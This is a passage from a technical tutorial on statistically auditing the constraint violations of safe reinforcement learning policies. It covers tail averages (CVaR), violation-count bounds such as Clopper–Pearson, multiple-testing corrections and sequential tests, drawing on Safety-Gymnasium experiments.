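The misreading also appears in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, which simulates algae producing the pigment lutein. It compares 500 trajectories under a learned model with 500 under the full simulation. For one constraint, the 1st-to-99th-percentile band from the simulation lies inside the band from the model, and the paper concludes that the model's band contains 99% of the simulated trajectories. But a band between those percentiles covers 98% of the values at each step, so as many as 12% of whole trajectories could leave it over six steps. The safety result doesn't depend on this reading, because the paper also counts whole trajectories, and all 500 met all three constraints.

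The average curve inside a band can also mislead. If half of a robot's episodes pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, their average path goes through it. The lutein study plots the average control settings of a conventional controller and notes that they probably don't represent what the controller did.

### Plotting each episode's worst value

The remedy is to reduce each episode to its worst value before comparing episodes. Petsagkourakis and colleagues first rewrite every limit as a function g that is positive only when the process breaks the limit. For a nitrate limit of 800, they use g = nitrate/800 − 1, so 0.02 means 2% over the limit and −0.01 means 1% below it. They then take the largest value over all constraints j and all steps t:

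$$M(\tau) = \max_{j,\,t}\ g_j(s_t).$$

M is above zero exactly when an episode breaks a limit at some recorded step. In a histogram of M with a line at zero, episodes with violations fall to the right of the line and near misses fall just to the left. The share of episodes on the right is the share with at least one violation, regardless of how the steps depend on one another.

An auditor who still wants a band can build one that contains whole episodes. For each episode, the auditor finds the curve's largest distance from the average at any step, measured in standard deviations at that step. If this distance is 3.4 or less for 95% of the recorded episodes, a band extending 3.4 standard deviations either side of the average contains the whole curve for those episodes. This band will be wider than a 95% pointwise band unless the same episodes are extreme at every step.

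A cumulative-cost curve never falls, so an episode that exceeds the budget at any step also exceeds it at the end. The share of curves above the budget at the final step therefore equals the share of episodes that violate it, if the auditor has extended the curves of episodes that ended early.

### Crowded plots and hand-picked episodes

When an auditor draws 1,000 curves in one panel, they merge into a solid block and may cover the few that cross the limit. Making the curves transparent shows where most of them lie but makes a lone violation almost invisible. A better method is to draw the compliant episodes in pale grey, draw the violations on top in a strong colour, and print the number of violations and episodes in the panel. Plotting software that keeps only every fourth point of a 1,000-step curve can also drop a one-step excursion. Keeping the worst value in each group of four steps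 avoids this.

Showing only a few episodes makes a plot readable but lets its author choose flattering ones. Even an honest choice of "typical" episodes leaves out rare violations. Tetteh and Fleming reduce this risk in their cumulative-cost plots by using consecutive evaluation seeds, 4000 to 4039, and drawing all 40 episodes. The plots still cover only one policy per task, and a violation as rare as the one in 200 episodes on Walker2d would not appear in most sets of 40.

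The caption should state whether the plot shows random episodes or the worst ones. Random episodes give a fair impression of how often violations happen. The worst episodes are more useful for finding out what went wrong, but they don't show how common violations are, because a few are enough to fill a panel.

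## Measuring the average cost and the worst episodes

Plots show how costs vary, but an auditor who wants to compare a policy with a limit needs numbers. The simplest is the *sample mean*, the sum of the episode costs divided by the number of episodes, which estimates the expected cost that the usual constraint limits. A *quantile* is a cost that a stated share of episodes does not exceed. The 90% quantile, for example, is the smallest cost x such that at least 90% of episodes cost x or less. The tail average over the worst fraction α is the average of all the quantiles above 1 − α:

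$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u(C)\,du,$$

where q_u is the quantile at level u. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. For 100 episodes and α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}.$$

They call a policy *tail-safe* if this figure is within the budget.

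In the earlier example, 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, the 90% quantile is 0 and the tail average is 100. The quantile would still be 0 if those ten episodes had a cost of 900 each, because it does not depend on how high the costs above it are. The mean would still be 10 if all 100 episodes had a cost of 10. The tail average leaves out the 90 episodes with the lowest costs, and it would still be 100 if one episode had a cost of 1,000 and the rest had none.

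Some papers define the tail average as the mean of all costs at or above the quantile. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) and *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) both do this. The result equals the average of the worst 10% when costs vary continuously, but not in this example. The 90% quantile is 0 and every episode has a cost of at least 0, so this definition averages all 100 episodes and gives 10 instead of 100. Safety costs often have many ties at zero, so an auditor should sort the costs and average the top ten. Papers also label the worst 10% differently. Enwerem and colleagues use the confidence level, 0.9, while Tetteh and Fleming use 0.1.

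The tail average and the violation count can rank policies differently. With a budget of 25, a tail-safe set of 100 episodes can contain up to nine violations, for example nine episodes with a cost of 26 and 91 with a cost of at most 16. But a single episode with a cost above 250 makes the set fail the test. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiment with different numbers of hazards, the policy trained with one hazard had ten violations and a tail average of 40.9. The policy trained with two hazards had six violations but a tail average of 116.2, so those six must have had a mean cost of at least 177.

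### Tail averages on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail averages of five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. Three are the Lagrangian algorithms described earlier, and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, also constrain expected cost. The figures come from the 100-episode tests described earlier and are averaged over the available training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Tail average | Tail average ÷ budget | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
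|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
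| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

No result is tail-safe. Every row except CPO's has a mean cost over budget, so an auditor could reject those policies without calculating a tail average. CPO's worst ten episodes contribute 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, and the other 90 average about 5.7. CPO's figures are averages over three policies, so one of the three could have had a mean above the budget.

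In a second comparison, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail average, taken over the worst tenth of episodes, of 204 on PointPush1, where a robot pushes a box. Almost all of the cost therefore came from that tenth. The paper gives the ratio as 10.2, but it can't exceed 10 because costs are never negative, and the excess comes from rounding the mean down to 20. SAC-Lagrangian had a similar pattern on the same task, with a mean of 8 and a tail average of 76.

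In the two main comparisons, only these three results have an average mean cost within the budget and an average tail cost above it. Their returns were 2.9, −0.1 and 0.0, so the policies hardly did their tasks. The results show that a policy with a low mean cost can still have very high-cost episodes, but they include no policy that performs its task well, meets the budget on average and exceeds it in the tail.

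### Tighter constraints and the contrast with locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of strengthening the constraint on PointGoal1:

- One group of policies learned to predict which states lead to a violation, and minimised that risk wherever they predicted one.
- Another group used the remaining-budget input and the penalty from Sauté RL.
- A third group used a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
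- The last group predicted a range of future costs for each state and action, and penalised the average of the highest predictions.

As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the tail average stayed above about 130. The researchers tested 17 policies in the standard way, including one with no constraint, and none was tail-safe. Nine further training runs on PointButton1 used the last two methods and also failed, with returns near zero and tail averages of 200 to 420. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the consistency across configurations is better evidence than any single figure.

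Policies for locomotion tasks did much better. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three tasks, with tail averages of 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Ant and 1.0 on Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every training run on Ant and Walker2d, even though it constrains only the mean.

OQ-SAC penalises the highest quarter of its predicted costs. A version that penalised the average of all predicted costs was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where the researchers tested it, so the focus on high costs was unnecessary there. Lowering the training budget also produced tail-safe policies in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian, trained with a budget of 10 instead of 25, produced a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, but PPO-Lagrangian did not produce one on that task with budgets of 25, 10 or 5. These comparisons used one training run per setting.

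An algorithm that penalises a tail average in training can still have a high tail average when tested. WCSAC, which assumes that future costs follow a normal distribution and penalises the estimated average of the worst 10%, had a tail average of about 180 on Hopper. WCSAC estimates discounted future costs, so an auditor can't use its estimate in place of a test.

Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast using their scatter plots, where safe episodes with high returns were common only in locomotion. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty strong enough to keep it away from them also keeps it from the goal. A runner, however, can stay below a speed limit and still move forward.

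The experiment with different numbers of hazards gives this some support. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail average rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail average reached 397. But the two-hazard policy did not fit this pattern, no setting was tail-safe, and each setting had only one training run. The paper is a preprint, and its main comparisons use one to five training runs per result.

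### The error in a tail average

Each of these tail averages is also computed from only ten episodes per policy, so one episode can change it a lot. If the cost of one of those episodes were 1,000 higher, the tail average would rise by 100, which is four times the budget, while the mean would rise by only 10.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 0.5%. Its true mean cost is 5, and its average over the worst 10% of episodes (the tail average) is 50, twice the budget. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimated tail average is always a multiple of 100, so it is never close to 50. About 61% of such tests would contain no costly episode and would classify the policy as tail-safe.

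The estimate also tends to be too low. For example, if a policy has a 10% chance of a cost of 100 in each episode and no cost otherwise, its true tail average is 100. About 45% of 100-episode samples contain fewer than ten costly episodes, so their estimates fall below 100. The other samples contain ten or more, but their estimates can't exceed 100 because no episode has a higher cost. Over many audits, the estimate would average about 88.

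More episodes reduce the error. Enwerem and colleagues estimate the tail average from a smoothed version of the sample, which spreads each observed value over nearby ones. On a heavy-tailed example, their estimate improved as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000, although they caution that larger samples may not make the whole estimated distribution much more accurate. Smoothing cannot supply severe episodes missing from the sample, such as the one with a cost of 1,000 in the example above.

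An auditor can also get a rough margin of error with the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded costs. This fails in the most worrying case, when all 100 recorded costs are zero, because every resample is also all zeros and the margin of error appears to be zero.

### Upper bounds on the mean and the tail average

A safer approach is to calculate an upper confidence bound that holds for any distribution of costs up to a known maximum. For independent episodes with a cost between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives

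$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar{C} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with confidence 1 − δ, where C̄ is the sample mean. The margin depends on the largest cost that could occur, so a policy whose recorded costs are all low gets the same margin as one whose costs vary widely.

GS and colleagues used this bound for a TRPO-Lagrangian policy on the Ant task. Over 10,000 episodes, its mean cost was 29.78 and the upper bound was 44.78. They wanted 90% confidence across nine noise settings together, so δ is 0.1/9 for each. The margin of 15 then implies a maximum episode cost of 1,000, which is reached when every step is costly. None of the 10,000 episodes had a cost above 100, but the auditor can't use 100 as the maximum, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a value that no episode could exceed, and a costlier episode might still occur.

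The same researchers calculated lower bounds on return, with an even larger margin. On PointGoal1, a policy with a mean return of 21.72 had a lower bound of −278.27, because the assumed range of returns was about 20,000. The bound is valid but almost useless for judging how well the policy performs.

The *empirical Bernstein bound* is often much tighter because it uses the sample variance, V:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar{C} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

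The maximum B now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. For the Ant policy, costs between 0 and 100 with a mean of 29.78 can have a variance of at most about 2,091. With the same confidence and assumed maximum of 1,000, the upper bound on the mean is therefore at most about 32.5, compared with 44.78 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The auditor can bound a tail average with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of episodes at or below any given cost is at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) lower than the share in a sample of n episodes, for all costs at once. To get an upper bound, the auditor raises the lowest-cost share ε of the sampled episodes to the maximum cost and recalculates the tail average. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 12.2%. This is more than a tenth of the episodes, so the bound on the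 average of the worst tenth is the maximum cost, 1,000, and rules out nothing.

Costs are never negative, so ten times an upper bound on the mean is also a valid upper bound on the tail average over the worst 10% of episodes. The table gives 95% bounds for the most favourable case, in which every recorded episode has a cost of 0 and the maximum possible cost is 1,000.

| Episodes | Mean, Hoeffding | Mean, Bernstein | Tail average, DKW | Tail average, ten times Bernstein |
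|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 122 | 87 | 1,000 | 869 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 8.6 | 387 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.9 | 122 | 8.6 |

With 100 episodes, none of these methods can confirm that the mean or the tail average is within a budget of 25. For the mean, the Bernstein bound requires 346 cost-free episodes and Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,397. For the tail average, using ten times the Bernstein bound as the limit requires about 3,400 episodes, and the DKW bound requires about 240,000. When no recorded episode has any cost, bounding the probability of a costly episode, as in the next section, gives tighter results than any of these methods.

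### How long costly steps last

The mean and the tail average both use total cost, so neither distinguishes one long stay in a hazard zone from many brief contacts. Eckel and colleagues proposed measuring duration with the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). They illustrate it with two trajectories of similar total cost. In one, the agent spends eight steps in a row inside a forbidden area, while in the other it moves along the edge and never stays inside for more than three.

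EMCC was designed for use during training, when the policy keeps changing. Each episode's score is the length of its longest unbroken run of costly steps divided by the length of the episode. The highest score is taken from each batch of episodes that the learner collects, and these batch values are averaged over a third of the training. The reported experiments average only the highest 10% of batch values, which makes EMCC a tail average of durations.

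Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms with three seeds each. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a simple task they designed with a forbidden circle, CPO and WCSAC both incurred cost on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst episodes included much longer violations. WCSAC's final policy was safer on average, with a mean cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO, against a limit of 5. A developer who trains on a physical robot would care about both results.

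An unsafe policy can still have a low EMCC. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden area. Its final policies had a mean cost of about 9, well over the limit, but the crossing was short, so its EMCC was among the lowest. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the average cost.

Batch size also affects the comparison. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes at a time, and the other three collected one. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a violation that lasts for 80% of the episode, and the rest contain none. With batches of 20, about 18% of batches include such an episode, so the highest 10% of batch values average 0.8. With single episodes, the same behaviour gives an average of only 0.08. This could explain part of the gap on another task, where TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.58 late in training and SAC-Lagrangian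 had 0.21. It can't explain CPO's advantage over WCSAC, because CPO had the larger batches.

An auditor of a frozen policy can avoid this problem by recording each episode's longest run of costly steps and reporting the mean and tail average of those lengths. Dividing by episode length, as Eckel and colleagues do, prevents a policy from looking safer because its episodes end early. But a robot that spends five of its ten steps in a hazard zone then scores worse than one that spends 100 of 1,000 there. If harm builds up with exposure, as with heat or radiation, the auditor should report the number of steps or seconds instead.

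The longest series can also understate exposure. A robot that spends nine steps in a hazard zone, leaves for one step and returns for nine more gets the same score as one that enters once for nine steps. The total cost distinguishes them, so the auditor should report it too.

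## From a count of violations to a bound on their probability

Counting violations ignores how large or how long each one was, but it makes the statistics much simpler. An episode either breaks the limit or doesn't, so the auditor no longer needs to know the largest cost that could occur. If the n episodes are independent and each has the same violation probability p, the number of violations K follows the binomial distribution:

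$$\Pr[K=k] = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose which k of the n episodes are violations. The task, the policy's network and the distribution of costs affect the count only through p. The auditor knows n and k, and needs an upper bound on p.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

A high violation probability makes a low count unlikely. If p were 20%, for example, a set of 100 episodes would contain ten or fewer violations only 0.6% of the time, so an auditor who counts ten can rule out 20% with some confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the value p_U at which the chance of k or fewer violations has fallen to δ:

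$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The sum strictly decreases as p_U increases, so the equation has a single solution whenever k is less than n. Software usually computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, the form GS and colleagues use.

The bound has confidence 1 − δ for any n and any true violation probability p. It falls below p only when the observed count k is so low that, under p, the probability of k or fewer violations is less than δ. All the counts that low have a combined probability of less than δ, so the bound is too low in at most a fraction δ of audits.

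For ten violations in 100 episodes, the 95% upper bound is 16.4%. Papers often report a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. That interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, so the data are consistent with true rates that differ by more than a factor of three. A lower bound is useful for rejecting a policy. If p were 5%, ten or more violations would occur in only 2.8% of audits, so this count is strong evidence that the policy's violation rate exceeds a 5% target.

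The textbook alternative adds and subtracts about two standard errors, which gives 4.1% to 15.9% here. It fails when violations are rare. If the audit observes no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. GS and colleagues reject this method for safety work because its intervals contain the true value less often than they should near 0% and 100%.

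Clopper–Pearson errs in the other direction, toward caution, because counts are whole numbers. With 100 episodes and a true p of 5%, the 95% bound is too low only when the count is 0 or 1, which happens 3.7% of the time, not 5%. Vincent and colleagues describe a tighter bound that removes this slack by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes. It achieves the stated confidence exactly over many audits, but two auditors with the same count would report different bounds, and a safety case needs a bound that anyone can recompute from the count. After a test with no violations, one auditor in 20 would draw a number above 0.95 and report that the policy never fails.

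### No violations and the rule of three

When k = 0, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)ⁿ = δ. Its solution is

$$p_U = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is approximately 3/n. This approximation, known as the *rule of three*, is always slightly higher than the exact bound. After 100 episodes without a violation, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. At 90% confidence the numerator is 2.3, and at 99% it is 4.6. A two-sided 95% interval for the same 100 episodes extends to 3.6%, so the auditor should state whether a reported bound is one-sided or two-sided.

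In Tetteh and Fleming's 200-episode tests, the HalfCheetah policy had no violations and the Walker2d policy had one. The Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% upper bounds of 1.5% and 2.35% on their respective violation probabilities. These data can't establish which policy has the higher true rate, and it could be the HalfCheetah policy even though the observed rates were 0% for HalfCheetah and 0.5% for Walker2d.

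When no audited episode has any cost, the count can also bound the average cost more tightly than the methods of the previous section. If none of 100 episodes has any cost, the probability of a costly episode is at most 2.95%. With a maximum cost of 1,000 per episode, the mean cost is then at most 29.5, compared with 87 from the Bernstein bound. Confirming a mean of 25 or less takes 119 cost-free episodes instead of 346. Confirming that the average of the worst 10% of episodes is 25 or less takes 1,197 instead of about 3,400.

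### How many episodes an audit needs

GS and colleagues calculate the smallest number of episodes needed to certify, with 90% confidence, that the violation probability is at most 5%. This number depends on how many violations the auditor finds. The last column of the table gives the chance that a policy passes if its true violation probability is 3%, as it should.

| Violations found | Episodes needed | Observed rate | Chance that a 3% policy passes |
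|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% | 32% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% | over 99.9% |

In every row, a policy with a violation probability above 5% has at most a 10% chance of passing. The rows differ in how often they reject policies below that threshold. A test that demands 45 clean episodes rejects three out of four policies with a 3% violation probability, while one that permits 100 violations in 2,275 episodes accepts nearly all of them. A longer test therefore helps a lot when the developer expects a rate close to the threshold, but a short one is enough if they expect almost no violations.

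Vincent and colleagues recommend considering the tightness of the bound as well as its confidence level when choosing the number of episodes. They measure tightness by how far the bound falls on the pessimistic side of the true value on average, using the true value that makes this average gap largest. Their software finds the smallest number of episodes that keeps this largest average gap below a chosen size.

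Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra episodes. If no violations occur, certifying that the violation probability is below 5% takes 59 episodes at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%. Lowering the threshold p requires many more, because the number of violation-free episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

### Ten of twelve policies fail an audit

In a preprint of October 2026, GS and colleagues applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to 12 policies, which they had trained with four algorithms on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One task gave the four-legged Ant a speed limit, and the other two were the easier goal task with a car and with the Point robot. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which maximise reward alone, and their Lagrangian versions, which also penalise cost. The researchers froze each trained policy and ran it for 10,000 episodes without added noise.

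An episode counted as a failure if the policy exceeded a budget of 100 or missed its goal. The unconstrained PPO policy on Ant shows why missed goals have to count. When the researchers added noise to its observations, it never exceeded the budget but missed its goal in about 86% of episodes.

To pass, a policy needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its failure probability. The table gives the percentage of episodes that failed in each way and the upper bound, also in percent, on the probability of either failure.

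| Task | Algorithm | Missed goal | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 15.55 | 97.51 | 99.13 | 99.33 | Fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58 | 79.72 | 80.93 | 81.82 | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.46 | 99.78 | 99.88 | 99.94 | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.04 | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.00 | 19.52 | 19.52 | 20.44 | Fail |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10 | 3.74 | 13.69 | 14.49 | Fail |
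| Car | TRPO | 0.00 | 19.70 | 19.70 | 20.63 | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64 | 3.00 | 4.60 | 5.10 | Fail |
| Point | PPO | 0.00 | 10.60 | 10.60 | 11.32 | Fail |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80 | 2.02 | 7.75 | 8.38 | Fail |
| Point | TRPO | 0.00 | 12.28 | 12.28 | 13.05 | Fail |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80 | 2.09 | 2.87 | 3.28 | Pass |

Only two policies passed. Nine would have passed if the researchers had counted only missed goals, and five if they had counted only episodes over budget. On both driving tasks, the unconstrained policies never missed a goal but went over budget in 11% to 20% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian reduced that to between 2% and 4%, but missed its goal far more often.

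The combined rule makes the test stricter without weakening its safety result, because the probability of any failure is at least as high as the probability of going over budget. But it counts a harmless failure to arrive the same as a dangerous episode. The Ant policy that passed had no episode over budget, so all of its failures were failures of the task. An auditor should report the over-budget rate and the task-failure rate alongside the combined one. Each algorithm was trained only once per task, so the results describe these 12 policies and are weak evidence about the algorithms.

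### Trained to a limit of 25 and judged at 100

The Lagrangian policies were trained to keep their average cost within 25, but the audit counted an episode as over budget only if its cost exceeded 100. Some gap is reasonable, since the limit of 25 applied only to the average. But by Markov's inequality, a policy whose average cost is exactly 25 could exceed 100 in almost a quarter of its episodes, so meeting the training limit does not guarantee meeting the 5% threshold, even at the higher budget. PPO-Lagrangian on Ant exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes, so its average cost must have been more than three times its training limit.

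GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian results for other budgets. The table gives the upper bound on the failure probability, averaged over nine settings, one with no disturbance and eight with small disturbances to observations, actions or both.

| Task | Budget 25 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 | Budget 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 79.5% | 37.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Car | 46.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
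| Point | 47.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

On all three tasks, the average bound is at least 45% with a budget of 25 and falls below the 5% threshold with a budget of 250.

These averages don't directly give the undisturbed results at a budget of 25, but other figures show that the Ant policy would fail. Its mean cost without disturbances was nearly 30, and no episode cost more than 100. If a share q of episodes cost more than 25, the mean can't be higher than 25(1 − q) + 100q, so q must be at least 6%. For the Point robot, the small disturbances barely changed the result at a budget of 100, where all nine bounds lay between 3.1% and 3.5%. Its undisturbed result at 25 is therefore probably close to the average of 47.5%, which would also be a fail.

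Both passes therefore depend on the higher budget. All three TRPO-Lagrangian policies also had mean costs of 29 to 30, so on these samples they exceeded even the average limit they were trained to meet. A budget of 100 may be right for some uses, but the auditor should choose it based on the harm an episode can do, before seeing the costs.

### Reporting the best of several saved versions

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a policy chosen before the test. As noted earlier, picking the saved version, or checkpoint, with the fewest violations makes the count too low. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each with a violation probability of 1%, and the developer tests each on 100 new episodes. One checkpoint has a 37% chance of a clean test. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean test is

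$$1-(1-0.99^{100})^{20} \approx 99.99\%.$$

The best checkpoint is therefore almost certain to show no violations in its test, although it is no safer than the others. The developer's bound of 2.95% would still be true, because the real figure is 1%. But suppose every checkpoint has a violation probability just above 2.95%. Each then has a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. A developer who reports only that checkpoint, claiming 95% confidence, would publish a false bound in almost two out of three such cases.

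Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes restores the guarantee. If no new episodes are available, the developer can account for the 20 attempts by replacing δ with δ/20, which widens the bound. For 100 episodes without a violation, the 95% bound then rises from 2.95% to 5.8%. This correction covers all the checkpoints at once, so it holds however the developer chooses among them, even if testing them on the same layouts makes their results similar. But the developer must count every version tested, including those from abandoned training runs.

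### Testing many conditions

An auditor who tests one policy under several conditions may want all the bounds to hold together. With nine independent tests at 90% confidence, the chance that all nine bounds are correct can be as low as 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error probability δ equally among the M tests, so each test uses δ/M. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any bound is wrong is then at most δ, even if the tests are not independent.

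GS and colleagues applied this correction to each group of noise settings, as they did for the mean cost. The undisturbed results in the table of 12 policies belong to groups of nine, so each of those bounds has 98.9% confidence.

The car with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes. It would pass with an ordinary 90% bound, which is about 4.88%, but it fails with the corrected bound of 5.10%. For the same 460 failures, the corrected bound was 5.13% in a group of 12 settings and 5.14% in a group of 15. Both verdicts are valid because the bounds support different claims. The ordinary bound is valid for an auditor who planned a single test, and the corrected bound is for an auditor who will publish a map of all the settings in which the policy is safe.

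The correction loosens the bound only slowly as the number of tests, M, grows, because the bound depends on the logarithm of M. For a test with no violations, the numerator in the approximate bound is ln(M/δ). At 90% confidence, it rises from 2.3 for one condition to 4.5 for nine and 6.9 for 100. With nine conditions, certifying a violation probability of at most 5% takes 88 episodes without a violation per condition, instead of 45 for a single condition. The total still grows quickly, to 792 episodes, because each condition needs its own test.

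An auditor must also decide which tests to correct together. GS and colleagues corrected within a group of settings for one policy, but not across policies. Their 12 undisturbed bounds have a combined error of up to 12 × 1.11%, or 13.3%, so all 12 hold with at least 86.7% confidence. The loss of confidence is small here, but it would matter more to a buyer who audits 50 policies from different suppliers and installs whichever ones pass.

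### Stopping when the result looks good

GS and colleagues suggest that an auditor doesn't always need to run 10,000 episodes. The auditor could start with a small test and collect more episodes only while certification still looks possible. This saves time, but the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes the number of episodes was fixed in advance, so the stated confidence is wrong if the auditor uses GS and colleagues' sample sizes as a stopping rule.

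Suppose a policy has a violation probability just above 5%. The auditor stops and certifies it after 45 episodes with no violation, after 77 with at most one, after 105 with at most two, or after 132 with at most three. The policy would pass any one of these tests alone just under 10% of the time. An auditor who applies them in sequence would certify it about 20% of the time, twice the permitted error, and further checks would raise this figure.

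The car policy shows why an auditor might be tempted to extend a test. GS and colleagues tested it without disturbances in three separate experiments of 10,000 episodes each, and it failed each time, with bounds between 5.10% and 5.32%. In total, 1,400 of the 30,000 episodes were failures. If the three sets of episodes don't overlap, the combined bound at 98.9% confidence is 4.95%, which would pass. An auditor who had planned 30,000 episodes could report that result, but not one who added the second and third sets because the previous bound was too high.

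If the auditor plans only a few checks, the Bonferroni correction is enough. With four checks and 90% overall confidence, each check uses δ = 2.5%, so the auditor needs 72 episodes without a violation, instead of 45, to stop at the first check.

An auditor who wants to check after every episode needs the confidence sequence mentioned earlier, a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … that satisfies

$$\Pr[\,p \le U_n \text{ for every } n\,] \ge 1-\delta.$$

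*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses confidence sequences to estimate failure rates of ordinary software. The bounds must hold at all sample sizes at once because the results so far determine where to sample next.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to compare each candidate value of p with an average over all possible values. After k violations in n episodes, the ratio is

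$$M_n(p)=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

If p is the true value, this ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of episodes, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The auditor can therefore discard every p for which the ratio has reached 1/δ. After n episodes with no violations, the upper bound on p is 1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n). For n = 100, this is 7.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 2.95% for a test of fixed length. Certifying that p is at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 142 episodes without a violation, whereas the fixed-length test takes 45. Other confidence sequences are tighter, but all of them give looser bounds than a fixed-length test because they let the auditor stop at any time.

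### Sequential tests

Statistical model checking, which verifies systems by sampling their behaviour, often requires only a decision, not a bound. The standard tool is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The auditor chooses an acceptable violation probability and an unacceptable one, such as 2% and 5%, and after each episode calculates how much more probable the results are under one than the other.

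Each clean episode multiplies the likelihood ratio of a 2% violation probability to a 5% one by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The auditor accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 10 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/10. A policy with a violation probability of 5% or more then has at most a 10% chance of acceptance, and one with 2% or less has at most a 10% chance of rejection. Acceptance takes 75 episodes if there are no violations. Each violation raises the number of clean episodes needed by about 29, and three violations in the first few episodes lead to rejection.

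The test can thus reject a bad policy very quickly, whereas a fixed test always runs all 10,000 episodes. But the faster test gives no guarantee for policies with a violation probability between 2% and 5%, which it may accept or reject. The auditor must choose both values beforehand, and moving them closer together makes the test longer.

### Bayesian bounds

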